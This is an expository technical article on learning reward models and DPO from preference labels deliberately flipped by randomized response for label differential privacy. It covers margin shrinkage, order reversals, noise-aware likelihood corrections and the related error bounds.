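# Learning reward models from deliberately flipped preference labels

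## Why preference labels are flipped on purpose, and how a reward model learns from them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the answers a language model might produce. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Training adjusts the model so that its scores fit many such picks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these scores are then used to train the language model. Some researchers randomly reverse each pick with a known probability q, below one half, before storing it as a preference label. They do this mainly for privacy, since a stored label then doesn't show for certain which answer the person preferred. The reversals also make the labels noisier, and it is not obvious how much of the intended scoring a reward model can still learn from them.

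*Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (Qi, Wang and Wang, 2026) trains language models on answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. One survey question asks how often journalists cover the country's elections fairly. Suppose a chatbot gets that question and produces two answers. Answer A is that coverage is mostly fair and that complaints come from the losing side. Answer B is that coverage regularly favours one party. An annotator picks B, and the database gains a row with the prompt, the two answers and a single bit recording the choice. The bit is the only part of the row that comes from the annotator, and where trust in the press divides along party lines, it is a decent guide to how that person votes.

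Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, argue that choices on political or ethical prompts can expose a person's beliefs or group membership, which could lead to harassment or discrimination at work. A label can leak if someone copies the stored data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to major AI companies, may have exposed sensitive company and user data. This is evidence that such suppliers suffer breaches, but not that anyone's preference labels leaked. Labels can also leak through the trained model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the averaged survey answers of different regions and found that an attacker had a high chance of telling which region a record came from. Because the attack exposed regions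 rather than individuals, it only indirectly supports the worry about a single annotator.

### From choices to scores

Write r(x, A) for the reward of answer A to prompt x. The margin m is the reward of one answer minus the reward of the other. Reward modelling usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how margins turn into choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(m), where m = r(x, A) − r(x, B) and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

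A margin of 0 gives A an even chance, a margin of 1 gives it 73% and a margin of 3 gives it 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled this kind of learning up to deep neural networks, compared this conversion from margins to chances to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' points is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

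To fit the scores, a developer takes each stored comparison, computes the margin of the chosen answer over the rejected one, and adjusts the network to lower the average of

loss = −log σ(margin).

If the chosen answer is 3 ahead, the loss is about 0.05. If the two are level, it is 0.69, and if the chosen answer is 3 behind, it is 3.05. The loss is also about twenty times as steep in the last case as in the first. Comparisons that contradict the current scores therefore have the largest effect on the network's updates, whether or not their labels are right.

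A single choice cannot determine the size of a margin m. Suppose many people compare the same two answers, and A wins a fraction p of the comparisons. The average loss is then −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m), which is lowest where σ(m) = p, or m = log(p/(1 − p)). If A wins 73% of the time, the margin is about 1. The size of the reward difference therefore depends on how often people disagree, and random flips change that rate. Most real pairs get only one label, so the network has to combine evidence from similar pairs.

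Only the margin between the scores of two answers to the same prompt is meaningful here. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions predict the same choices and lead to the same trained language model if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone. A score of 4, for example, is meaningless without another answer's score to compare it with.

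Rafailov and colleagues also showed that a developer can do without a separate reward model. In RLHF the language model π learns to earn reward while staying close to a reference model π_ref, and a number β sets how heavily drifting away counts against it. The best possible π under these terms has a closed form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, the formula gives the reward in terms of the language model:

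r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of every margin. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts the remaining difference into −log σ(margin) and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. If β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the implicit margin is 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. A flipped label swaps the chosen and rejected answers in this loss, just as it does in the loss of an ordinary reward model.

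### Randomized response

The flipping procedure is older than machine learning on preferences. Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, wanted honest answers from people who are reluctant to confide in an interviewer and tend to refuse or lie. In one version of the method, the interviewee spins a pointer out of the interviewer's sight. With probability 1 − q (Warner's p), it lands on "true" and the person truthfully states which of two groups they belong to; otherwise they state the opposite. The interviewer hears the answer but cannot know whether it is true.

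The share of the population in a group is still recoverable. If a true share t belongs to it, the share who claim to is

(1 − q)t + q(1 − t) = q + (1 − 2q)t.

Subtracting q from the reported share and dividing by 1 − 2q gives t. With q = 0.25 and 55% of people claiming membership, the estimate is (0.55 − 0.25)/0.5 = 60%. Warner showed that this estimate is right on average, although it needs a larger sample than truthful answers would. When q = 1/2, the reported share is one half whatever t is, so the survey gives no information about t.

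A preference label is binary, like the answer in Warner's survey. The annotator's choice is stored unchanged with probability 1 − q and reversed with probability q. If annotators prefer A to B in a share p of comparisons, A wins a share q + (1 − 2q)p of the stored ones, so flipping multiplies the distance between A's share and one half by 1 − 2q. Warner wanted a single proportion, so he could recover it by subtracting q from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2q. But a reward model predicts a different proportion for each pair, and most pairs are labeled only once, so any correction has to go into the loss.

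The modern account of what the flips protect is label differential privacy. Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, define it for a randomized training procedure M. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in the label of one example. M is ε-label differentially private if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S].

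The number ε is the privacy budget, and a small ε means that one label has little effect on the output. A looser form of the definition adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side, but randomized response does not need it.

The proof that it does not is short. Let the annotator's true choice change from A to B while everything else stays the same. The chance that the stored label is "A" falls from 1 − q to q, and the chance that it is "B" rises from q to 1 − q. Either probability changes by a factor of (1 − q)/q. Training works only from the stored labels, so the probability of any resulting model can change by no more than that factor. Setting (1 − q)/q = e^ε gives

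q = 1/(1 + e^ε).

Xu, Sun and Cheng (2024), in *Rate-Optimal Rank Aggregation with Private Pairwise Rankings*, use this conversion for comparisons in general, and *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies it to the labels of RLHF. Some values:

| Privacy budget ε | Flip probability q | 1 − 2q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.462 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.762 |

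At ε = 1, more than a quarter of the labels are flipped, and the better answer's lead over the worse one is less than half as large in the stored labels as in the original ones.

Jiang and colleagues state the guarantee as a limit on what an attacker can infer. Seeing the output multiplies or divides the attacker's odds about the label by at most e^ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who had no idea which answer the annotator in the example chose can become 73% sure it was B after finding "B" in the database. An attacker who was already 80% sure, perhaps from knowing the annotator's party, can get to about 92%. The guarantee limits only how much the label adds to what the attacker already suspected.

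The privacy guarantee also covers only one label at a time. Qi and colleagues note that protecting a respondent who contributes n records uses up a budget of n times ε. If an annotator answers fifty prompts that all bear on the same political leaning and always picks the same side, about 37 of the fifty stored labels will point that way at ε = 1. The annotator can plausibly deny any one of those labels, but an observer can still infer the leaning from the overall pattern. Randomizing the same label again on each training pass would also weaken its protection, because an observer would get several independent readings of the same choice. Ghazi and colleagues therefore randomize each label once and reuse the result in every pass.

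Flipping the label does not protect the text of the comparison. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, defend this by arguing that prompts typically come from a dataset that is already public. The argument works for annotators hired to judge a fixed list, but it is much weaker for a chatbot's users, who write their own prompts and may mention a diagnosis or a legal problem. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) addresses this harder case by protecting the prompt, answers and label together, and observes that much of the recent literature protects only the label.

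### Who does the flipping

What the guarantee means depends on where the flip happens. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes two settings. In the local setting, each person randomizes their own data and releases only the result. Preference labels are then flipped on the annotator's side, before collection, and no clean copy exists anywhere else. In the central setting, a trusted party holds the clean data, and only what it publishes, such as a trained model, has to satisfy the definition.

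If a company receives clean labels and flips them before writing them to disk, the arrangement falls somewhere between the two. A thief who later copies the disk gets only flipped labels, but annotators must trust the company when it collects the clean ones. Local flipping removes that need. It also lets each person choose their own ε, as Xu and colleagues propose. They argue that this kind of protection may reduce misreporting, as Warner originally hoped.

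Instead of flipping labels, a trusted holder of clean labels can add noise to the training loss, as Chowdhury and colleagues do in their central method, or to the individual training steps. Local privacy implies central privacy but not the reverse, so the local guarantee is stronger, and it requires more labels for the same accuracy. Deliberately flipped labels are used mostly in the local setting, where the developer knows q but has never seen a clean label.

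### Flips as controlled noise

Apart from privacy, researchers flip labels to test how a training method copes with mistakes. Human labels already contain an unknown number of mistakes, so researchers add more at a known rate. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard protocol, which is to pick a fixed share of the pairs at random and swap the chosen and rejected answers. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, likewise add label noise to stress-test a variant of DPO. In a large dataset, flipping an exact number of labels gives nearly the same result as flipping each label independently with the same probability. It matters more that the experimenter keeps the original labels and can therefore measure how much the flips have distorted what the model learns, which a developer working with locally flipped labels cannot do. Because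 the original labels contain human errors, a flip rate of 0% in these experiments does not mean the data is clean.

Reward models were trained with flip probabilities before either use became common. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random. Half of those answers would match the intended choice anyway, so this is equivalent to a flip probability of q = 0.05, and the predicted chance that A wins becomes 0.9σ(m) + 0.05. They did not flip any labels on purpose. They made the assumption because people slip at a constant rate even when one option is far better, whereas under the plain Bradley–Terry model the chance of a wrong choice shrinks towards zero as the margin m grows. They list this among several changes that helped in early experiments. Their 10% was a fixed guess about people, whereas in randomized response q is known because the flip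 rate is set in advance.

### Order and value

Recovering the true reward from flipped labels can mean two things. Order recovery means ranking the answers to a prompt as the true reward does. Value recovery means reproducing the true margins between them, which is stricter because correct margins guarantee the correct order, but not the reverse. For example, if three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, a model that learns rewards of 0, 0.3 and 0.9 has recovered the order but not the margins.

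A developer who generates sixty-four answers and keeps the best one needs only the reward model's ranking. Training a language model against the reward also depends on the size of the margins, because the reward is weighed against a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the closed form above, r appears only as r/β, so halving every margin has the same effect as doubling β, and the language model stays closer to the reference model than the developer intended. Margins also determine the predicted win probabilities, which are of little use if every margin is too small.

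Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, shows that swapped labels can shrink a reward model's margins with little change in its accuracy. Wu trained reward models on a public set of human comparisons, swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels and using the ordinary loss with no correction. For the smaller of two networks, the average margin fell by half once about 16% of the labels were swapped. The share of pairs it ordered correctly dropped by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% swaps and was still above 61% at 30%.

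Flipping each label with probability q multiplies the distance between a win probability and one half by 1 − 2q. This factor is positive as long as q is below one half, so the answer that people prefer more often stays ahead in the stored labels. With enough labels and a sufficiently flexible model, training can therefore recover the order of the answers even if it doesn't account for the flips. It can recover the true margins only if the loss uses q.

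## What flipping does when the training ignores it

If annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, the formula from Warner's survey gives A's win probability in the stored labels:

p̃ = q + (1 − 2q)p.

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, use the same formula for any yes-or-no labels. Because p̃ and p always lie on the same side of one half, a developer with enough labels for a single pair can tell which answer people prefer without knowing q.

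A reward model, however, gives each answer one score and computes each pair's probability from the difference between the two scores, instead of keeping a separate probability for each pair. Whether it ranks many answers correctly therefore depends on how the flips change these differences, or margins.

### Shrunken and capped margins

Uncorrected training on one pair settles at the margin m̃ for which σ(m̃) equals the stored win rate. If the true margin is m, then p = σ(m), and substituting this into the formula for p̃ gives

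m̃ = log(p̃/(1 − p̃)) = log[((1 − q)e^m + q) / (q·e^m + 1 − q)].

Near m = 0 this curve has slope 1 − 2q, so small margins are multiplied by about that factor. When m is large, the terms with e^m dominate and the fraction approaches (1 − q)/q. The learned margin therefore never exceeds log((1 − q)/q), however much better one answer is. Under randomized response (1 − q)/q = e^ε, so the cap is the privacy budget ε.

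| True margin | True win probability | Learned margin, q = 0.1 | Learned margin, ε = 1 (q = 0.269) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.42 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.83 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.14 | 0.98 |
| no limit | 100% | 2.20 | 1.00 |

The cap exists because uncorrected training treats reversed labels as real disagreement. At q = 0.1, an answer that everyone prefers still loses a tenth of its stored comparisons. In clean data, an answer with a margin of 2.2 would lose the same share.

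In their work on private reward estimation, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that randomized response reduces the log-odds of the more likely choice to at most 1 − q times their original value. The actual reduction is larger: if the original log-odds are m, the new log-odds are below (1 − 2q)m for every positive m, and the proportional loss grows with m. At q = 0.1, log-odds of 1 keep 78% of their size, while log-odds of 5 keep only 43%.

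### Why no set of scores fits the stored labels

If all margins shrank by the same factor, the stored labels would still follow a Bradley–Terry model with smaller rewards. They don't, because the shrinkage is uneven. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C, a test that Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace to 1955 in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. The true margins pass this test because they are differences between scores, but flipping takes more off one large margin than off two small ones that add up to it. Adding the learned margins along a chain of comparisons therefore gives a larger gap than comparing its two ends directly.

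Xu and colleagues prove that labels from randomized response no longer follow the Bradley–Terry model even when the original choices did. Their example has three items with rewards spaced log 2 ≈ 0.69 apart and a flip probability of 1/3. Each item originally beats the next one down two times in three, and the top item beats the bottom one four times in five. In the stored labels, these rates fall to 5/9 and 3/5. If each item beats the next one down at odds of 5 to 4, a Bradley–Terry model must give the top item odds of 25 to 16 against the bottom one, or about 61%. The stored rate is 60%, so no set of scores matches all three pairs.

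The mismatch of one percentage point does little damage by itself in this example. Most of the error comes from the shrinkage. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best uncorrected fit puts neighbouring items about 0.21 apart instead of 0.69. Collecting more labels doesn't fix this, because the estimate converges to 0.21. This is what Xu and colleagues mean when they warn that methods built for the Bradley–Terry model can give biased estimates on flipped labels, even though the model was right for the original choices.

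### How a worse answer can overtake a better one

Margins that don't add up can also reverse the order of answers. For example, four answers to one prompt might have true rewards A = 5, B = 3, E = 1.5 and C = 0. Annotators compare only the pairs A–C, B–E and E–C, each very many times, and q = 0.1.

| Pair | True margin | Original win rate | Stored win rate | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
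| A–C | 5 | 99.3% | 89.5% | 2.14 |
| B–E | 1.5 | 81.8% | 75.4% | 1.12 |
| E–C | 1.5 | 81.8% | 75.4% | 1.12 |

The fit places A 2.14 above C. It places B 1.12 above E and E 1.12 above C, which puts B 2.24 above C. The fit therefore ranks B above A, although A's true reward is higher by 2. Raising A's true reward would not fix this, because A's fitted margin over C cannot exceed 2.20. B, with a true reward of 3, would still rank above A if A's true reward were 100.

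The developer could not detect the error from the stored labels. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia prove in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* that when an item has been compared with only one other, the best fit reproduces that pair's win rate exactly. This applies to A and B, at the two ends of the chain, and once they are fitted, the scores match the E–C win rate too. The reward model therefore fits every stored win rate perfectly and orders all three compared pairs correctly, and the error appears only in a pair that nobody compared.

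Direct comparisons of A and B move the fitted scores in the right direction, because A wins 80% of them even after the flips. Noothigattu and colleagues also show that each additional win of A over B can only raise A's score relative to every other answer. But the scores are fitted to the old labels as well as the new ones. Suppose the three original pairs have 1,000 comparisons each and the labels fall in their expected proportions. Ten direct comparisons then reduce B's lead from 0.10 to 0.03, and about sixteen put A back in front. With stronger privacy, at ε = 1, B leads by 0.23 and A needs about 93 direct comparisons to catch up. These numbers are modest, but a developer has no particular reason to collect labels for that pair.

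Even without flips, a Bradley–Terry fit can contradict a direct majority if the choices do not follow the model. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, X beats Y by 3 to 2 and Z by 3 to 2, while Y beats Z by 10 to 1. The best fit puts Y 0.32 above X, because fitting the lopsided result raises the likelihood more than fitting the two narrow ones. Among random three-item datasets in which the majorities form a clear ranking, they find that the fit contradicts this ranking about 17% of the time. If clean labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the fit agrees with the majorities once there are enough labels, but flipping removes this guarantee. Flipped Bradley–Terry labels are still more regular than random majorities. With unlimited labels, the fit always ranks three answers correctly, and a reversal requires at least four.

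Research on classification with noisy labels explains why a large network does not solve this. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, for the logistic loss and many others, a model that can give every input its own value still puts its predictions on the correct side of one half after symmetric flips. Restricted models have no such guarantee. For any flip rate above zero, Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, construct a dataset that a standard family of algorithms learns easily without noise but cannot learn to better than 50% accuracy with it. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, attribute that failure to the type of model, a linear separator, rather than to the losses or algorithms.

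A reward model is a linear separator of pairs, even if it can give each answer any score. A pair can be written as a list with +1 for one answer, −1 for the other and 0 everywhere else, and the margin is then the sum of the entries weighted by the scores. A network that takes both answers as input together and predicts the winner directly doesn't have this restriction, so it can match the stored win rate of every pair. But its predictions may not form a single ranking, and van Rooyen and colleagues note that richer models need more data.

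### When the order survives

The result in the four-answer example depends on which answers are compared and how often. If annotators compare every pair equally often, uncorrected training keeps the order. Hamilton and colleagues explain that at the best Bradley–Terry fit, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. When all pairs are compared equally often, an answer's expected wins rise with its score, so answers with more wins get higher scores. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls this a familiar result and describes it using sports teams, which the fit ranks by their won–lost records.

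Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model fitted to unlimited labels on pairs drawn uniformly at random ranks answers by their average probability of beating the others, which voting theorists call the Borda count. The theorem does not require choices to follow a Bradley–Terry model, so it also applies to flipped labels. Flipping each label with probability q < 1/2 changes an average win probability b to q + (1 − 2q)b, so flipped labels lead to the same ranking as clean ones, whatever people's preferences are.

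The ranking may still be poor. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Even clean labels would rank that information too low, given how much it matters to the few who need it, and flipping labels neither causes nor fixes this.

In the four-answer example, comparing all six pairs equally often gives fitted scores of 2.87 for A, 1.77 for B and 0.89 for E, relative to C. The order is right again, and each score is between 57% and 60% of its true value. A's lead over C is now larger than the single-pair cap of 2.20, because the cap limits only the gap implied by that pair's own labels. When other answers lie between A and C, the gaps between neighboring answers can add up to more than the cap.

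Two answers can come out in the right order even if the whole schedule isn't balanced. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the fit never ranks A below B if A won more of their direct comparisons and, against every other item, had more wins and fewer losses than B. If B scored higher, swapping the two scores would make the observed results more likely. Flips keep the better answer ahead against every shared opponent, so with plentiful labels it is enough for A and B to be compared with each other and to have the same number of comparisons against each of the other answers. In the failing example, A was compared only with C, and B only with E.

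Many preference datasets cannot satisfy such conditions. HH-RLHF, the public dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues use, has only two replies per conversation, so a conversation has no schedule to balance. What the reward model learns about one conversation affects another only through features their replies share, such as length or politeness.

For this situation there is a result from regression theory. Li and Duan, in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989), studied what happens when an analyst assumes the wrong curve between a weighted sum of features and an outcome. Uncorrected training makes just this mistake. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, the stored label depends on the two answers only through their true margin, but the curve is q + (1 − 2q)σ(m) and the developer assumes σ(m). Li and Duan show that the estimated weights still converge to the true ones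 up to a common factor, under three conditions:

- The loss is convex in the weighted sum, as the usual Bradley–Terry loss is.
- The average loss has a proper minimum.
- For any weighted sum of the features, its expected value given the true margin is a linear function of that margin. Gaussian features satisfy this, as does any elliptically symmetric distribution.

Here the features are the differences between the two answers' features. When the conditions hold, all margins shrink by the same factor, so every pair keeps its order, including pairs that nobody compared. The factor is close to 1 − 2q if most true margins are small, and lower if they are large. If the features are Gaussian, q = 0.1, and the true margins have a standard deviation of 1, the factor is about 0.74.

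The distributional condition is hard to meet. Many traits of an answer, such as a refusal or a factual error, are either present or absent, so the features that record them are not Gaussian. In the four-answer example, the features only record which answers are in the pair, and the order is not preserved. The theorem therefore explains how uncorrected training can do well, but a developer can't rely on it for a particular dataset. The experiments discussed later examine how much margins shrink in real language models.

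### The effect on a trained policy

The policy is the language model that a developer trains against the reward. By the closed form given earlier, the best policy's odds of choosing A over B are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(margin/β). As β approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, and as β grows without limit, it stays at the starting model (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024, *Provably Robust DPO*).

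Shrinking every margin by the same factor has the same effect as raising β, so a developer who knows the factor can undo it. If every margin is 0.74 of its true size, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.074 gives the intended policy.

No single β can undo uneven shrinkage. For example, there might be two prompts with two answers each, where the starting model gives either answer with equal probability. On the first prompt, the answers differ slightly in style and have a true margin of 1. On the second, one answer is sound and the other is dangerous, and the true margin is 5. With β = 1, a policy trained on the true rewards would give the better answer 73% of the time on the first prompt and 99.3% on the second. With the uncorrected margins for q = 0.1, these figures fall to 68% and 89.5%, so the policy gives the dangerous answer about one time in ten instead of one in 150. Lowering β to 0.43 restores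 the 99.3%, but the policy then chooses the slightly better style 86% of the time instead of the intended 73%.

The size of this problem depends on β. For a pair fitted on its own, the cap lets training multiply the starting model's odds by at most e^(ε/β). At ε = 1 and β = 1, that factor is 2.7, too little to suppress a bad answer that the starting model often gives. With β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000 and will rarely matter.

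Picking the best of several sampled answers needs only the order of their rewards, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also argues, so it tolerates even or uneven shrinkage. But a reversal in the four-answer example would make it return B when A was available. A trained policy would also favour B more than the starting model does, at every value of β, and a smaller β would strengthen the mistake.

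Flipping distorts DPO's implicit margins in the same way. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan point out that flips change the log-odds of a preference, which biases what DPO learns. Their method changes the loss to address this, as do the other methods that use a known q.

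## Putting the known flips into the likelihood

Uncorrected training goes wrong because σ(margin) predicts the annotator's choice, while the stored label may be the reverse of that choice. A developer who knows q can predict the stored label instead. Write h for the model's margin in favour of the answer that the label reports as the winner. The label can name this answer for two reasons: the annotator preferred it and the label stayed as it was, or the annotator preferred the other answer and the label was reversed. The noise-aware likelihood adds up the probabilities of these two cases and takes the negative logarithm as the loss:

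loss = −log[(1 − q)σ(h) + qσ(−h)].

With q = 0, this is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The scores are still ordinary rewards, and only the step from scores to predicted labels changes. At q = 0.1, a model with a margin of 5 predicts that the better answer wins 89.5% of the stored comparisons, so fitting that rate no longer pulls the margin down to 2.14.

### Why the true reward has the lowest loss

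If a pair has true margin m, the better answer wins in the stored labels at rate q + (1 − 2q)σ(m), and a model with margin h predicts a rate of q + (1 − 2q)σ(h). The average loss is lowest when the predicted rate equals the actual rate, which happens only at h = m because q is below one half.

If the original choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the true rewards reach this minimum on every pair, so no other scores can have a lower total loss. Other scores match that loss only if they give the same margin on every compared pair. If chains of comparisons link all the answers to a prompt, those margins determine the margin between any two answers, so the true reward is the only minimizer, apart from a constant for each prompt. In the four-answer example, the fitted score is now 5 higher for A than for C and 3 higher for B than for C, which restores the correct order.

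This argument assumes unlimited labels, a model that can represent the true reward, and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the earlier example, no scores match all three win rates, and ordinary training on clean labels puts Y 0.32 above X although the majority prefers X. With flips at ε = 1 and unlimited labels in the same proportions, the noise-aware fit puts Y only 0.15 above X. The gap changes because the corrected loss gives lopsided pairs less weight relative to close ones, which changes the compromise between the three rates. The unbiased loss, covered in the next section, avoids this problem because its average equals the clean loss for every set of scores.

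### Forward correction

The same method is older in classification, where *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) named it forward correction. It works for any number of classes and uses a matrix T of the probabilities that each class turns into each other class. Forward correction multiplies the network's predicted probabilities by T before comparing them with the noisy labels. For two classes and symmetric flips, T contains only q and 1 − q, and the result is the noise-aware likelihood. The paper proves that, for a sufficiently flexible network and an invertible T, the corrected loss on noisy labels has the same minimizer as the original loss on clean ones.

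The idea is older than the name. Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, cite a use from 1998. For comparisons, *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) cites Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that ranks items from crowdsourced judgments and gives each annotator a separate probability of reporting the true preference. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers, which also leads to this likelihood.

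Patrini and colleagues found that the benefit of forward correction depended on the kind of noise. They trained two networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With 10% symmetric flips, forward correction raised one network's accuracy from 84.6% to 85.3% and lowered the other's from 85.2% to 85.0%. When they flipped 40% of one class and 5% of the other, it raised the first network's accuracy from 58.1% to 80.9%. The small effect under symmetric flips is unsurprising, because accuracy depends only on which class is more likely, and such flips shrink the margin between the classes without reversing it.

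### How much each label counts

The noise-aware loss has both a lower and an upper limit. It approaches −log(1 − q) when the model gives the response labeled as preferred a much higher reward than the other response, and −log q when it gives it a much lower one. At q = 0.1 these limits are 0.11 and 2.30, whereas the ordinary loss has no upper limit.

Its slope has a simple form under randomized response. Since (1 − q)/q = e^ε, the steepness of the loss at h is

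σ(h + ε) − σ(h).

Here σ(h) is the model's probability that the annotator preferred the reported winner, before accounting for the label. By Bayes' rule, the label multiplies the odds by e^ε, so the probability after accounting for it is σ(h + ε). Each label therefore moves the scores in proportion to how much it should change the model's estimate of what the annotator preferred. The ordinary loss treats the label as certain, so its steepness is 1 − σ(h).

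| Margin for the reported winner | Steepness, ordinary loss | Noise-aware, q = 0.1 | Noise-aware, ε = 1 (q = 0.269) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Suppose q = 0.1 and a label marks as preferred an answer that the model scores 3 below the other. The label raises the probability that the annotator really preferred this answer from 5% to only 31%. The label is therefore more likely to be a flip than a real choice, and it has about a quarter of the influence it would have in ordinary training. At a margin of −5, it has about a twentieth. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) derives the same reduction in influence for DPO, where the ordinary gradient is multiplied by (1 − 2q)σ(h)/[(1 − 2q)σ(h) + q]. This factor goes to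 zero as the model disagrees more strongly with the label.

The fading depends on the model's current scores, which may be wrong. If a pair has a true margin of 5 but the model has it at −5, most of its labels are correct, but the correct ones look like flips. At q = 0.1, the average push towards the right answer is then about 0.045, compared with 0.89 under the ordinary loss. At ε = 1, the figures are 0.007 and 0.72. This is less of a problem when training starts with all margins near zero, where the slope is close to its peak, than when it starts from a confident but mistaken model.

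### The loss of convexity

The ordinary loss is convex in the margin, which means that it never curves downwards. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the total loss is convex too, and a training procedure that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a valley above the lowest one. The noise-aware loss gives up this guarantee. Its second derivative is

σ′(h) − σ′(h + ε),

where σ′(h) = σ(h)σ(−h) is a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. The difference is positive only when h is closer to zero than h + ε is, so the loss is convex only for h above −ε/2. That boundary is −1.1 at q = 0.1 and −0.5 at ε = 1.

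This matters for the best-known error bound on the estimator, by Chowdhury and colleagues in their work on private reward estimation. They assume a reward that is a weighted sum of d features. B is the largest allowed length of the vector of weights, and L is the largest length of an answer's feature vector. Their theorem requires ε > 2LB. Leaving out constants and the terms for confidence and regularization, it then bounds the error after n comparisons by

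(1/γ) · (e^(ε + 2LB) + 1)/(e^(ε − 2LB) − 1) · √(d/n),

where γ is the smallest slope of σ over the allowed margins. The error is roughly the root-mean-square mistake in the margins of the compared pairs. As ε falls towards 2LB, the bound grows without limit, and below that value the theorem gives no bound at all.

The requirement comes from convexity. In their appendix, Chowdhury and colleagues calculate the curvature for each possible label, and their formula changes sign at h = −ε/2, matching the calculation above. Their proof requires positive curvature for both labels at every allowed set of weights. If the largest allowed margin is c, one of the labels can have h = −c, so the proof requires ε > 2c.

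The constant in the theorem doesn't quite match this condition. If each answer's features have length at most L, the difference between two answers' features can have length 2L, and the margin can reach 2LB. The paper uses c = 2LB in a later section, which would make the condition ε > 4LB. The published threshold of 2LB is correct if L instead bounds the length of the difference between the two answers' features.

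The condition excludes most cases of interest. At ε = 1, the proof covers only rewards whose margins all stay below 0.5, which means annotators prefer one answer over another at most 62% of the time. To allow a margin of 3, where annotators prefer one answer 95% of the time, ε must exceed 6, which means flipping fewer than one label in 400.

### A limit of the proof

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the estimator is of limited use under strong privacy, and they design a different loss that is convex for every ε. But the estimator's loss doesn't have to be convex for each possible label. At q = 0.1 and a true margin of 3, its curvature at the true reward is 0.040 for labels that favor the better answer and −0.169 for labels that favor the worse one. Because 86% of the stored labels favor the better answer, the average curvature is still positive, at 0.011. The average is positive for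 any margin and any q below one half.

The average loss can curve downwards far from the true reward, but it still falls in the direction of the true reward. For a single pair, it falls as h moves towards the true margin from either side. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, moving the weights in a straight line towards their true values also moves every margin towards its true value, so the total loss falls all the way. With unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, this loss therefore has no spurious local minima at any ε above zero. Random variation in a finite sample can create some, and a deep network's loss has others, with or without flips.

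*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* proves a finite-sample bound for the same estimator that holds for every ε above zero. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the mean squared error is of order

e^R/(1 − 2q)² · (log N)/n,

apart from a small approximation term. N measures how many distinct reward functions the model can represent, and the true reward must be among them. The proof compares likelihoods instead of using curvature. The fitted reward must explain the stored labels at least as well as the true reward does. With enough labels, a wrong reward is unlikely to manage this unless its predicted win rates for the stored labels are close to the correct ones. Flipping shrinks differences between win rates by the known factor 1 − 2q, so close stored rates imply close original rates and, for bounded rewards, close margins.

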